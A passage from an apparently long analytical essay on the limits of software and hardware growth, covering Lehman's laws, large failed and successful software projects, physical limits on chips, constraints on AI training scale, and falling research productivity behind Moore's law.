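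Studies of complexity give more mixed results. Mens describes a 2010 study in which Darcy and colleagues followed 108 fairly small open-source projects. They measured complexity by multiplying the coupling between modules by a measure of how unrelated each module's contents were. Complexity rose in 38 projects, stayed level in 53 and fell in 17. Mens takes this as evidence against Lehman's law, but 43 of the 53 level projects had not grown either, so they hardly test it. Complexity rose in 58 per cent of the other 65 projects. But 11 of the 17 projects whose complexity fell had grown, so growth does not always make a program more complex.

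The Mozilla web browser shows that a redesign can greatly reduce how far changes spread through a system. Alan MacCormack and colleagues traced which of its files depended on which others, directly or through other files. In April 1998, soon after Netscape published the code, a change to an average file could affect about 17 per cent of the system. By December, after a redesign, the figure was below 3 per cent. According to Mens, coupling then stayed low while the browser grew.

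OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their connections, gives some idea of what such work costs. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed in April 2014, let attackers read passwords and private keys. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that OpenSSL at the time had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and nearly 1,500 unresolved issues. New funding then paid for four full-time developers, and changes per month rose from 46 to nearly 170.

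OpenSSL's developers cut its code by 10.8 per cent, partly by deleting support for obsolete computers and insecure protocols. Average cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code, fell by 7.3 per cent. The code began to grow again in 2016, but its average complexity continued to fall, though the total may have risen because a larger program has more pieces. Paying a few salaries was enough to reverse years of neglect, so a lack of funding explains OpenSSL's earlier decline better than an intrinsic limit does.

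Torres, Baltes and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes*, tested four of Lehman's original five laws on 95 Java projects with 294,028 recorded changes. They used Shannon's entropy, which measures how unpredictable a set of symbols is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the frequency of each word or structural element in a file. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time has about 0.88 bits. The total entropy for all files trended upwards in every project, which Torres and colleagues count as support for the law of increasing complexity.

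This support is weak, because the total goes up whenever someone adds a file. Entropy's correlation with cyclomatic complexity also averaged only about 0.1. Entropy per file, which is a better guide, rose at first and then levelled off in 73 projects, kept rising in 21 and stayed flat in one. Most teams therefore seem to have brought it under control eventually, although the sample included only popular projects that were still active.

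Lehman also expected growth to be statistically smooth, but Torres and colleagues disagree. In 34 of the 95 projects, total entropy suddenly rose by 50 per cent or more at least once, and in 34 it had a drop of that size. Because growth is so uneven, a flat stretch in one project is poor evidence that it has reached a limit.

### Open-source code as a whole

In 2008 Amit Deshpande and Dirk Riehle found that the total amount of code in 5,122 popular open-source projects had grown exponentially from 1995 to 2006, doubling about every 14 months. At that pace it would have grown another 4,096-fold by the end of 2020, which was never likely because the number of programmers could not grow that fast.

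Dorner, Capraro and colleagues repeated the measurement in *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, using 172,833 projects listed by Open Hub, a website that tracks open-source development. The number of lines added each month grew exponentially until 2009 and peaked at about 184 million in April 2013. By the end of 2020 it had fallen to its 2005 level. The numbers of changes and contributors peaked in March 2013 and then declined too.

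Even if these figures are right, open-source code was still growing in 2020, though developers added fewer lines each month than in 2013. Dorner and colleagues list several possible reasons for the slowdown, including fewer volunteers, code too complex for newcomers, and software that already did most of what people wanted. They cannot tell from their data which of these reasons apply.

The data source may account for much of the decline. Open Hub had no activity data for about half the projects it listed, and the number of new projects dropped in 2011 for reasons Dorner and colleagues could not explain. They suspect the site had begun to miss newer and smaller projects.

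Their treatment of outliers may have added to the problem. They discarded any monthly figure above 553,097 lines, 708 changes or 26 contributors for a single project, which removed 38 per cent of all lines. A project that grew from 25 contributors to 30 would therefore have lowered the contributor total by 25. The filter excluded figures from Linux and Kubernetes, two of the largest open-source projects. Linux grew from about 17 million lines to about 28 million between 2013 and 2020, a period in which they reported that open source was declining.

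Researchers at the Software Heritage archive, which preserves publicly available code of every kind, found a very different pattern of exponential growth over more than forty years, with the number of new files doubling about every 22 months. Dorner and colleagues suggest that duplication explains part of the difference. Exact copies cannot explain it, because the archive's researchers counted identical files only once, but slightly altered copies still count as new. The archive also includes homework, personal websites and other material that Open Hub leaves out.

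The fall since 2013 is therefore doubtful, though the doubling every 14 months almost certainly ended. Totals like these are weak evidence about the limits of a single system, because a million small programs that never interact add a great deal of code without making any one of them harder to understand. Both series also end before coding agents began to write code on a large scale.

### Software in aircraft and cars

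Aircraft are a better test, because their programs have to work together and mistakes can kill people. In the late 2000s a group that included Boeing and Airbus set up the System Architecture Virtual Integration project. Its engineers found that the amount of software in airliners had doubled about every four years. They stopped their projection near 27 million lines of code because they estimated that developing that much would cost more than $10 billion, which they thought unaffordable.

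The estimate is plausible. With middle ratings, the COCOMO formula gives about 220,000 person-months for 27 million lines, or $4.4 billion at $20,000 a month, and the extra checking required for flight software could easily double that. But the limit is a practical one that depends on the price of the work. The project's proposed remedy was to test a computer model of the whole design for conflicts before anyone wrote the code.

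Airliners have stayed far below 27 million lines of code. The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, had about 4 million, and the usual figure for the 787, which followed in 2011, is 6.5 million. If the count had doubled every four years, the 787 would have had 64 million. Published counts differ in what they include, but hardly by enough to explain that difference. Boeing may have limited the software because more would have cost too much, or the 787 may not have needed more.

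Cars contain far more code. A widely quoted estimate from 2009 put a premium car at close to 100 million lines, running on 70 to 100 small computers. Much of this code is for navigation and entertainment, which need less checking than flight controls, and separate suppliers write much of it. A size that is unaffordable for one kind of product may therefore be normal for another. But combining the suppliers' code has been hard. Volkswagen set up its own software company, Cariad, in 2020, and Cariad's delays held back the electric Porsche Macan and the Audi Q6 e-tron.

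### The F-35

The F-35 fighter is the best-known current example of an aircraft delayed by its software. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the F-35's software at more than 24 million lines. Of these, 9.5 million were on the aircraft itself, about three times as many as on the F-22.

The F-35's makers have since been working on Block 4, a programme of hardware and software upgrades. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts the cost over $6 billion above the original estimate. The Pentagon expects to finish in 2031, about five years late, and with fewer new capabilities than it first planned. Many of these capabilities depend on Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion package of faster processors, more memory and new software. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days,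 mainly because of this package.

According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time in which the aircraft could perform all their missions also fell, from 38 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025. Spare parts have long been in short supply, but Air Force officials also attribute part of the 2025 decline to new aircraft whose software did not yet let them carry out every mission, according to a footnote cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

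GAO completed a later review in June 2026 that might have shown whether the upgrades were back on course, but the Pentagon blocked its publication, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (2026).

Some of the trouble comes from interactions among parts. The new capabilities need more power and cooling than the designers planned for, so the engine has to work harder and wears out sooner. Programme officials estimate this will add $38 billion to the fleet's lifetime cost. A team working only on the radar or the weapons could easily miss such an effect.

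Other causes lie in how the Pentagon bought the aircraft. GAO blamed much of the earlier cost growth on a decision to build aircraft while still developing them. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise* reports that GAO attributed the increase in Block 4's cost from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021 to added content, investment in tests and laboratories, and repeated schedule changes. The Pentagon also paid bonuses for on-time delivery, but let the contractor earn part of the bonus for aircraft up to 60 days late.

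### Two abandoned government systems

Lockheed Martin has delivered more than 1,100 F-35s, but some large projects deliver almost nothing usable. In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to replace the computers and displays in its air traffic control centres with the Advanced Automation System, and in 1988 it gave IBM the main contract. By 1994 the estimated cost had risen from about $2.5 billion to as much as $7.6 billion, and the FAA cancelled much of the programme. It had spent about $2.6 billion and judged about $1.5 billion of that wasted. The case fits Vinge's later forecast of ambitious systems that their owners abandon at great expense.

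The FAA required critical functions to be available 99.99999 per cent of the time, which allows about three seconds of downtime a year. It also kept changing its requirements and could not decide how electronic displays should replace the paper strips that controllers used to track each flight.

The FBI's Virtual Case File, a replacement for paper case records, was a much smaller system. The FBI hired the contractor SAIC in 2001, received about 700,000 lines of code, and abandoned the project in 2005 after spending about $170 million, including $105 million on code it could not use. Linux had more than 6 million lines by then, so the size of the code does not explain the failure. The requirements ran to more than 800 pages and kept changing, especially after the attacks of September 2001. The wider modernisation programme also went through five permanent or acting chief information officers.

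Both agencies eventually succeeded, so neither had reached a limit on how large a system it could build. The FBI's next system, Sentinel, came into general use in July 2012, after the bureau took over the work from its main contractor and gave it to a smaller team that delivered the software in short stages. The FAA finished installing a new system at its centres for high-altitude traffic in March 2015, more than four years late.

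### How often projects fail

The most quoted figures on how often software projects fail come from the *CHAOS* report, which the Standish Group, a consulting firm, published in 1994. It classed 31 per cent of projects as cancelled, 53 per cent as late, over budget or incomplete, and only 16 per cent as successful. The average cost overrun was 189 per cent.

Later researchers criticised both the sample and the definitions. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold noted in 2006 that other surveys found average overruns of about a third, and that Standish had apparently asked executives for stories of failure. In 2010 Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef showed that the "success rate" mainly measured how firms made their estimates, because a project counted as successful only if it met its original estimates of cost, time and functions. If a firm's cost estimates are too low as often as they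 are too high, its success rate cannot exceed 50%, however well it runs its projects, while a firm that doubles every estimate will score very well.

The Danish economist Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have compiled better records, covering more than 5,000 IT projects. These went 73 per cent over budget on average, but a minority of projects caused the overrun. Eighteen per cent exceeded their budgets by half or more, and their average overrun was 447 per cent. The other 82 per cent must therefore have come in about 9 per cent under budget on average.

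Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe this pattern with a power law, in which the chance of an overrun larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 1, overruns above 400 per cent are half as common as overruns above 200 per cent. If α is 1 or below, the average never settles, because larger samples keep including bigger overruns. A manager who budgets for the average overrun is then badly unprepared for the worst cases.

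They suggest that dependencies among components produce the long tail. This fits the earlier example, in which each change to a program forces almost one more on average, so most changes stay small but a few spread through much of the program. But a sponsor who deliberately underestimates a project's cost to get it approved can also create a huge overrun, and Flyvbjerg has long argued that sponsors do this. The shape of the distribution alone does not show which explanation is right.

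### Complexity, procurement and changing requirements

Paul De Palma, a programmer who became a computer scientist, blames business practice for failed software projects. In *The Software Wars*, published in The American Scholar, he describes a system he helped build at a consulting firm in 1986. A new manager tripled the number of programmers, set a deadline they could not meet, and chose a database product before the version they needed was finished. De Palma calculated that the finished system would fill a customer's hard disk several times over. The firm carried on but later cancelled the project.

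He compares this with military procurement, where buyers also rely on technology that does not yet exist and nobody wants to report bad news. He concludes that the problem with software "is not technical", but his own story suggests that it partly is. The size of the disk was a technical constraint, and he also says that a program soon becomes too complex for even its author to understand. A half-built bridge is visibly unfinished, but De Palma says he was told that every project he supervised was "90 percent complete" whenever he asked. Complexity makes bad management harder to detect, so the two causes reinforce each other.

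Changing requirements also do more damage to larger projects, even if complexity itself adds no difficulty. If the customer's requirements grow by 1 per cent a month, a six-month project has to deliver about 6 per cent more than its developers first planned, and a five-year project about 82 per cent more.

A survey of 412 British project managers, which Chris Sauer, Andrew Gemino and Blaize Horner Reich published in 2007, supports both explanations. The risk of poor performance rose with the effort a project required and with the number of times its targets or manager changed. About a quarter of even the smallest projects performed poorly, so size is far from the only cause.

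The FBI and the FAA each faced much the same problem twice, failing at first and eventually succeeding. These cases come closest to a controlled comparison, and they suggest that organisation mattered more than any intrinsic difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because the later teams had better tools and could learn from the first failure what users needed.

### Very large systems that work

Google's main code repository is far larger than any of the failed systems. In 2016 Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg reported that it contained about two billion lines of code in nine million source files, roughly fifty times the present size of Linux. About 25,000 developers used it. On a typical working day people made 16,000 changes and automated systems made another 24,000.

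The repository contains thousands of products and libraries rather than a single program, and nobody has to understand all of it. Many of these products and libraries depend on the same shared code. A developer who changes a shared library can find the code that uses it, and automated tests check much of that code before the change goes in. This takes a lot of computing and a large staff to maintain the tools, which a smaller organisation might not be able to afford.

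Google and the developers of Linux could also start with something small that worked and extend it while people were using it, so most mistakes showed up a few at a time. Simon's watchmaker Hora had the same advantage. The first FAA and FBI projects tried to replace large existing systems in a few big steps, and years passed before users could show the developers what was wrong. Still, we remember Linux and Google because they succeeded, and many programs that also started small were abandoned and never studied.

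Gradual growth is harder when a system has to be safe from the first day, but it is sometimes possible. The FAA introduced its new air traffic system first at the Salt Lake City and Seattle centres. Controllers there began by using it during quiet night shifts, with the old system ready to take over.

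## Physical limits on computing hardware

Linux and Google's repository could keep growing partly because the computers that compile, test and run their code kept getting faster. Physics limits how fast and efficient a computer can be, but today's hardware is still far from most of the limits that physicists can prove. Computing is currently held back by more ordinary constraints, such as heat, wiring, electricity supply and money.

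### The Landauer bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. A gas consisting of one molecule gives a simple derivation:

1. A box at temperature T contains one molecule and has a partition down the middle. The bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right.
2. Take out the partition. The molecule can now be anywhere in the box, which has volume V.
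3. Slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. The bit is now 0 whatever it was before, so the old value is gone.
4. One molecule exerts an average pressure of kT divided by the volume it occupies, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving the volume against this pressure takes kT ln 2 of work.
5. The gas finishes at the temperature at which it started, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

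At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the bound of kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experimenters confirmed the bound in 2012.

Cooling a computer does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 4 kelvin, each erasure can release 75 times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, which cancels the saving.

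The Landauer bound applies only to operations that discard information. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 discards nothing, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of such reversible steps. In principle, then, a computation requires no minimum amount of energy. Markov describes superconducting circuits that have operated below the bound, but says they apparently do not scale to large sizes.

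### From the bound to a real chip

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more energy-efficient chips could become using CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from silicon transistors. Its baseline is Nvidia's H100, a chip for training and running AI systems, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 250 million times the Landauer bound.

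That ratio greatly overstates the room for improvement, because one operation involves many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that the simplest circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and that about a tenth of them switch in each operation. If the circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit multiplication switches about 480 transistors.

A reliable switch also needs much more energy than the Landauer bound. The chance that random thermal motion carries a switch over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. That chance is one half when E equals the bound and about one in 30 billion when E is 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, then add energy for charging the wires between transistors and for control circuits.

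| Assumption | Joules per 16-bit operation | H100's energy use compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| One bit erased per operation | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 250 million times |
| 480 switches, each at the Landauer bound | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 500,000 times |
| Reliable switches, wires and control circuits (central estimate) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About 200 times |

The central estimate of a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023, and a factor of five either way would move the date by about six years. Conventional chips would therefore reach their limit between the late 2030s and about 2050. Nvidia's next major chip, the B200, improved efficiency by a factor of only about 1.6. The estimate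 excludes reversible circuits, optical connections and other departures from conventional design.

The most general limits are much further away. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) calculates from quantum mechanics that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πℏ operations per second, where ℏ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer became usable energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and correcting its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off. Lloyd's limit hardly matters this century, because a one-kilogram computer performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need more than 230 years to reach it even if its speed doubled every two years.

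### Heat and the end of faster clocks

Markov's survey compares limits from engineering, design, energy, space and the theory of computation. He finds that many are too loose to matter or can be avoided by changing one of their assumptions, although heat has already ended one exponential trend.

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps the processor takes per second. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to the number of transistors, their capacitance (the charge each stores per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter, a method now called Dennard scaling. If every dimension and the voltage fall by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and can run 1.4 times as fast on the same total power.

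Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and a lower threshold lets more current leak through when it is off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts raises the leakage tenfold. In a real one, the increase is somewhat smaller. The table shows what one generation of shrinking then does to a chip.

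| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Industry forecasters had expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz within a few generations, but Markov reports that processors of that generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

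Manufacturers instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip. If a core runs at 80 per cent of its former speed and voltage, its power use falls to 0.8³, or about half, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and do 1.6 times the work, if the work divides evenly between them. Graphics chips, which AI developers later adopted, extended this approach to thousands of small arithmetic units working at once.

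Some experts expected heat to stop progress in multicore chips as well. Markov cites a forecast that power limits would soon force designers to leave 99 per cent of a chip switched off at any time, and by 2014 executives at Microsoft and IBM had declared the multicore era over. Parallel chips have improved greatly since then, partly because designers used the extra transistors for specialised circuits that need less energy per operation.

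### The price of parallel computing

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that parallel processors speed up only the part of a job that can be divided. If that part is a fraction p of the original running time, N processors make the whole job faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95 per cent of a job can be divided among processors, 100 processors run it about 17 times as fast as one, and 1,000 processors about 19.6 times as fast. No number of processors can run it more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5 per cent still takes as long as before.

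Amdahl's law limits the speedup of a job of fixed size. In 1988 John Gustafson observed that people with more processors usually take on larger jobs, in which the part that can be divided among processors often grows faster than the rest. A web search company with ten times as many computers can search ten times as many pages in the same time. The law therefore hardly restricts search engines, but it does restrict programs in which each step needs the result of the one before.

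Space limits how fast even a perfectly divisible job can run. Markov considers a result by David Fisher the tightest of the general limits he reviews. In t steps, signals can reach only about t² processors on a flat surface, or t³ in a solid block, and each processor can perform at most t operations. The total is therefore at most about t³ operations on a surface and t⁴ in a block. Ignoring constant factors, a job of a trillion operations needs at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a three-dimensional one, no matter how many processors are available.

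### Wires, manufacturing and design

Since about 2000, wires have caused more delay in chips than transistors have. A thinner wire has more resistance, while a taller or wider one interferes more with its neighbours, so designers cannot make wires both fast and densely packed. By 2010 chips had up to 16 layers of wiring, some of it 32 times as coarse as the finest. By 2014, according to Markov, 50 to 80 per cent of the logic gates in high-performance chips only strengthened signals travelling along wires, and a signal could no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle.

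Moving data also takes more energy than calculating with it. In figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule, and fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 trillionths. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about 500 times as much energy as multiplying it, so a program is efficient only if it uses each number it fetches many times.

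Chipmakers have found ways around a well-known limit in manufacturing. They print circuits with light, and by Ernst Abbe's nineteenth-century formula, light of wavelength λ can form a spot no smaller than about λ/2.8 with the best modern optics. For the widely used 193-nanometre lasers, that is about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used those lasers for several generations of smaller features by distorting the printing masks so that the blurred image had the intended shape, and later by printing each layer in several passes.

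The size of atoms sets a harder limit. By 2014, the thinnest insulating layers in transistors were only a few atoms thick, and a few missing atoms could change how a transistor behaved. Manufacturers responded by shaping the current-carrying channel into a raised fin and wrapping the gate around it, which allowed a thicker insulating layer. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If spacing shrank equally in both directions, density would rise by only about 60 per cent in 15 years, whereas under Moore's law it would rise more than a hundredfold. Stacking transistors in layers could increase density further, but the lower layers are hard to cool.

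Designing and validating chips raises many of the same problems as building large software. Nobody can find the exact best arrangement of billions of transistors, so designers rely on approximate methods, and better methods can still bring substantial gains. One that Markov describes cut the power use of some Intel chips by 30 per cent. Mistakes are expensive because a manufacturer cannot rewire a chip after selling it. In 1994 a few missing table entries made Intel's Pentium divide some numbers wrongly, and the company set aside $475 million to replace the chips. Markov says that rising design costs had made the most advanced chips prohibitively expensive for products with small markets. He knows of no fundamental limit on design effort, so design cost remains a practical limit.

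### Communication delay in AI training

Training a neural network takes many steps, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes. In each step, the computers pass a batch of text forward through the network's layers, pass corrections back, and update the network. Adding chips can shorten each step, but not below the time it takes to start calculations and send results between chips.

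Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this to estimate the largest possible training run. They assumed a network of 100 blocks, each needing two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, with a delay of at least 9 millionths of a second each. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. One step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 millionths of a second, or 3.6 thousandths of a second.
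2. Three months allow about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each batch, the network can process about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
3. By a common rule, training makes the best use of computing power with about 20 tokens for each adjustable number, or parameter. The largest network is therefore one of about 430 trillion parameters.
4. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

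Long before that point, chips would spend more time waiting for data. With H100s and ordinary network connections, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to start falling noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest training run of 2024. Training runs were then growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the drop in efficiency in about three years and the maximum in about seven.

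The maximum is sensitive to the assumptions. It is proportional to the square of the batch size and of the training time, and inversely proportional to the square of the delay and of the number of blocks. Cutting the delay tenfold would raise the maximum a hundredfold, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that today's kinds of chips and networks could do much better than that. Batch size matters even more. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely improves each step, but researchers disagree about how quickly that size rises as models improve. On the most optimistic evidence, efficiency would not start to drop until 3 × 10³³ operations.

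Communication delay therefore limits present methods of training, but where that limit lies is very uncertain. The limit applies only to a single training run. A company answering questions from a million users can serve them on separate computers, because one user's answer does not depend on another's.

Money and data would probably run out first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even 10³⁰ operations, a twentieth of the maximum, would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. The 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens in the calculation are also nearly thirty times one estimate of all public human text, about 300 trillion tokens. Developers would therefore have to generate most of the data artificially or reuse human text many times.

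### Electricity, memory chips and money

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, considers whether power, chip manufacturing, data or communication delay would stop training runs from growing about fourfold a year. According to The Decoder, the study concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations could be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles. Such a run would be ten times the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to start falling, but a hundredth of their maximum.

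According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Much of this growth comes from making more chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, so the average chip was only about 20 per cent more powerful.

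If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, it improves by about 29 per cent a year, so when computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, electricity use nearly doubles annually. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's April 2025 projection that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* put the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts.

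For now, the main difficulty is getting enough power to one place in time, rather than generating enough in total. Nine gigawatts is only about 2 per cent of average US generation. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in April 2025 that data centres of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. The IEA also found that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. It thought grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, although this costs more and pollutes the local air.

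Memory is in short supply because AI chips need large amounts of fast memory. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it often waits for data even though that memory is unusually fast. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all memory of this kind. In October 2025 SK Hynix said that customers had already reserved its whole output for 2026, and in December Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers in order to supply larger customers. New chip factories usually take about two years to start production, so a shortage can last for years without being permanent.

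Capital may be the least predictable constraint. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an H100 cost about $30,000 to buy but only about $3,000 to power for five years. A company that can pay for the chips can therefore afford expensive electricity, but it needs investors who expect the computing to pay for itself. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) concludes that exponential growth in computing, investment and energy use will probably continue until 2030. A change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy are among the most credible reasons it might not.

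### Whether hardware growth ends or changes form

In the long run, physics supports the view that exponential growth in hardware must end. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, limits computing to 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year so that the heat it produces stays below 1 per cent of the solar energy that Earth receives. Ten million H100s would be far below this limit, but if that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the limit in about 22 years.

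Others reply that whenever one exponential trend in computing has ended, another has replaced it, as in Kurzweil's account of successive S-curves. When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers added cores. AI developers then moved to graphics chips, used numbers with fewer bits, and linked thousands of chips. Forecasters have several times wrongly predicted that progress would stop when one trend ended.

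What people count as growth in computing has changed from the speed of one processor to the output of a chip, and then to the total output of all the chips that companies buy. The later gains helped only with work that could be divided among processors. Some of these gains cannot be repeated for long. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can cut energy use about 16-fold, but reducing precision further would gain little. Buying more chips can sustain growth only while spending and electricity supply keep growing, and Moore's law already depended on a rising research effort.

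Both views predict rapid growth in AI computing and clock speeds close to today's for the rest of this decade, but they differ about the 2030s. If new exponential trends keep replacing those that end, AI computing might keep growing 2.5-fold a year and be about 9,500 times larger in ten years. If efficiency improved at its usual rate, about 13-fold over the decade, this growth would require about 730 times as much electricity. Epoch AI's figure of 5 gigawatts for the United States is based on the country having half of the world's AI capacity, which implies about 10 gigawatts worldwide. Multiplying that by 730 gives twice the world's present average electricity output.

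If AI data centres used ten times as much electricity as they do now, chips would still have to become about 950 times as efficient. That is well beyond the central estimate for conventional designs, so some other kind of hardware would have to do much of the computing by the mid-2030s. No candidate is yet in mass production, and a new kind of chip usually takes many years to reach that stage.

Growth is more likely to slow in the 2030s than to stop. If electricity use for AI grew by 20 per cent a year and efficiency kept improving by 29 per cent a year, computing would grow about 1.55-fold a year, or roughly 80-fold in ten years. That would be much slower than today's rate but still faster than Moore's law.

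## Rising research effort for each further advance

Even that slower growth assumes that chip designers will keep finding improvements at the usual rate. They have done so for decades only because the industry kept adding people to work on the problem. Output can therefore grow exponentially for a long time despite diminishing returns, so measuring output alone will not reveal them.

### The researchers behind Moore's law

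Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how quickly that cost has risen. They start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. To test this assumption, Bloom and colleagues divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of people working to improve it.

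"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses figures for research spending rather than headcounts, and divides each year's spending by the average income of American men with a degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired. A general pay rise therefore does not count as extra research, and less talented recruits count for less if firms pay them less.

For chips, they took the growth in transistors per chip as a steady 35 per cent a year, which doubles the number every two years. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and found that effort had risen 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate had not changed, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. The version that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 also says "more than 18 times". The yearly decline follows from the natural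 logarithm of the multiple:

ln 18 / (2014 − 1971) = 2.89 / 43 = 0.067

That is 6.7 per cent a year. The paper gives 6.8 per cent, using a multiple slightly above 18. At this rate research productivity halves about every ten years. The period contained 21 or 22 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

The estimated rise in research effort depends on which research is counted. About three-quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8 per cent were by 2010, so much of its later research may have had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, the estimated rise fell from 18-fold to eightfold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, but this mostly reflects the growth of a young company that did only 0.4 per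 cent of the industry's research in 1971. Even the eightfold rise implies that research productivity fell by 4.8 per cent a year.

### What counts as one idea

A more basic objection concerns the measure of output. Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the 18-fold fall in research productivity assumes that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar complaint. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first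 did, and it is hardly surprising if that takes more people.

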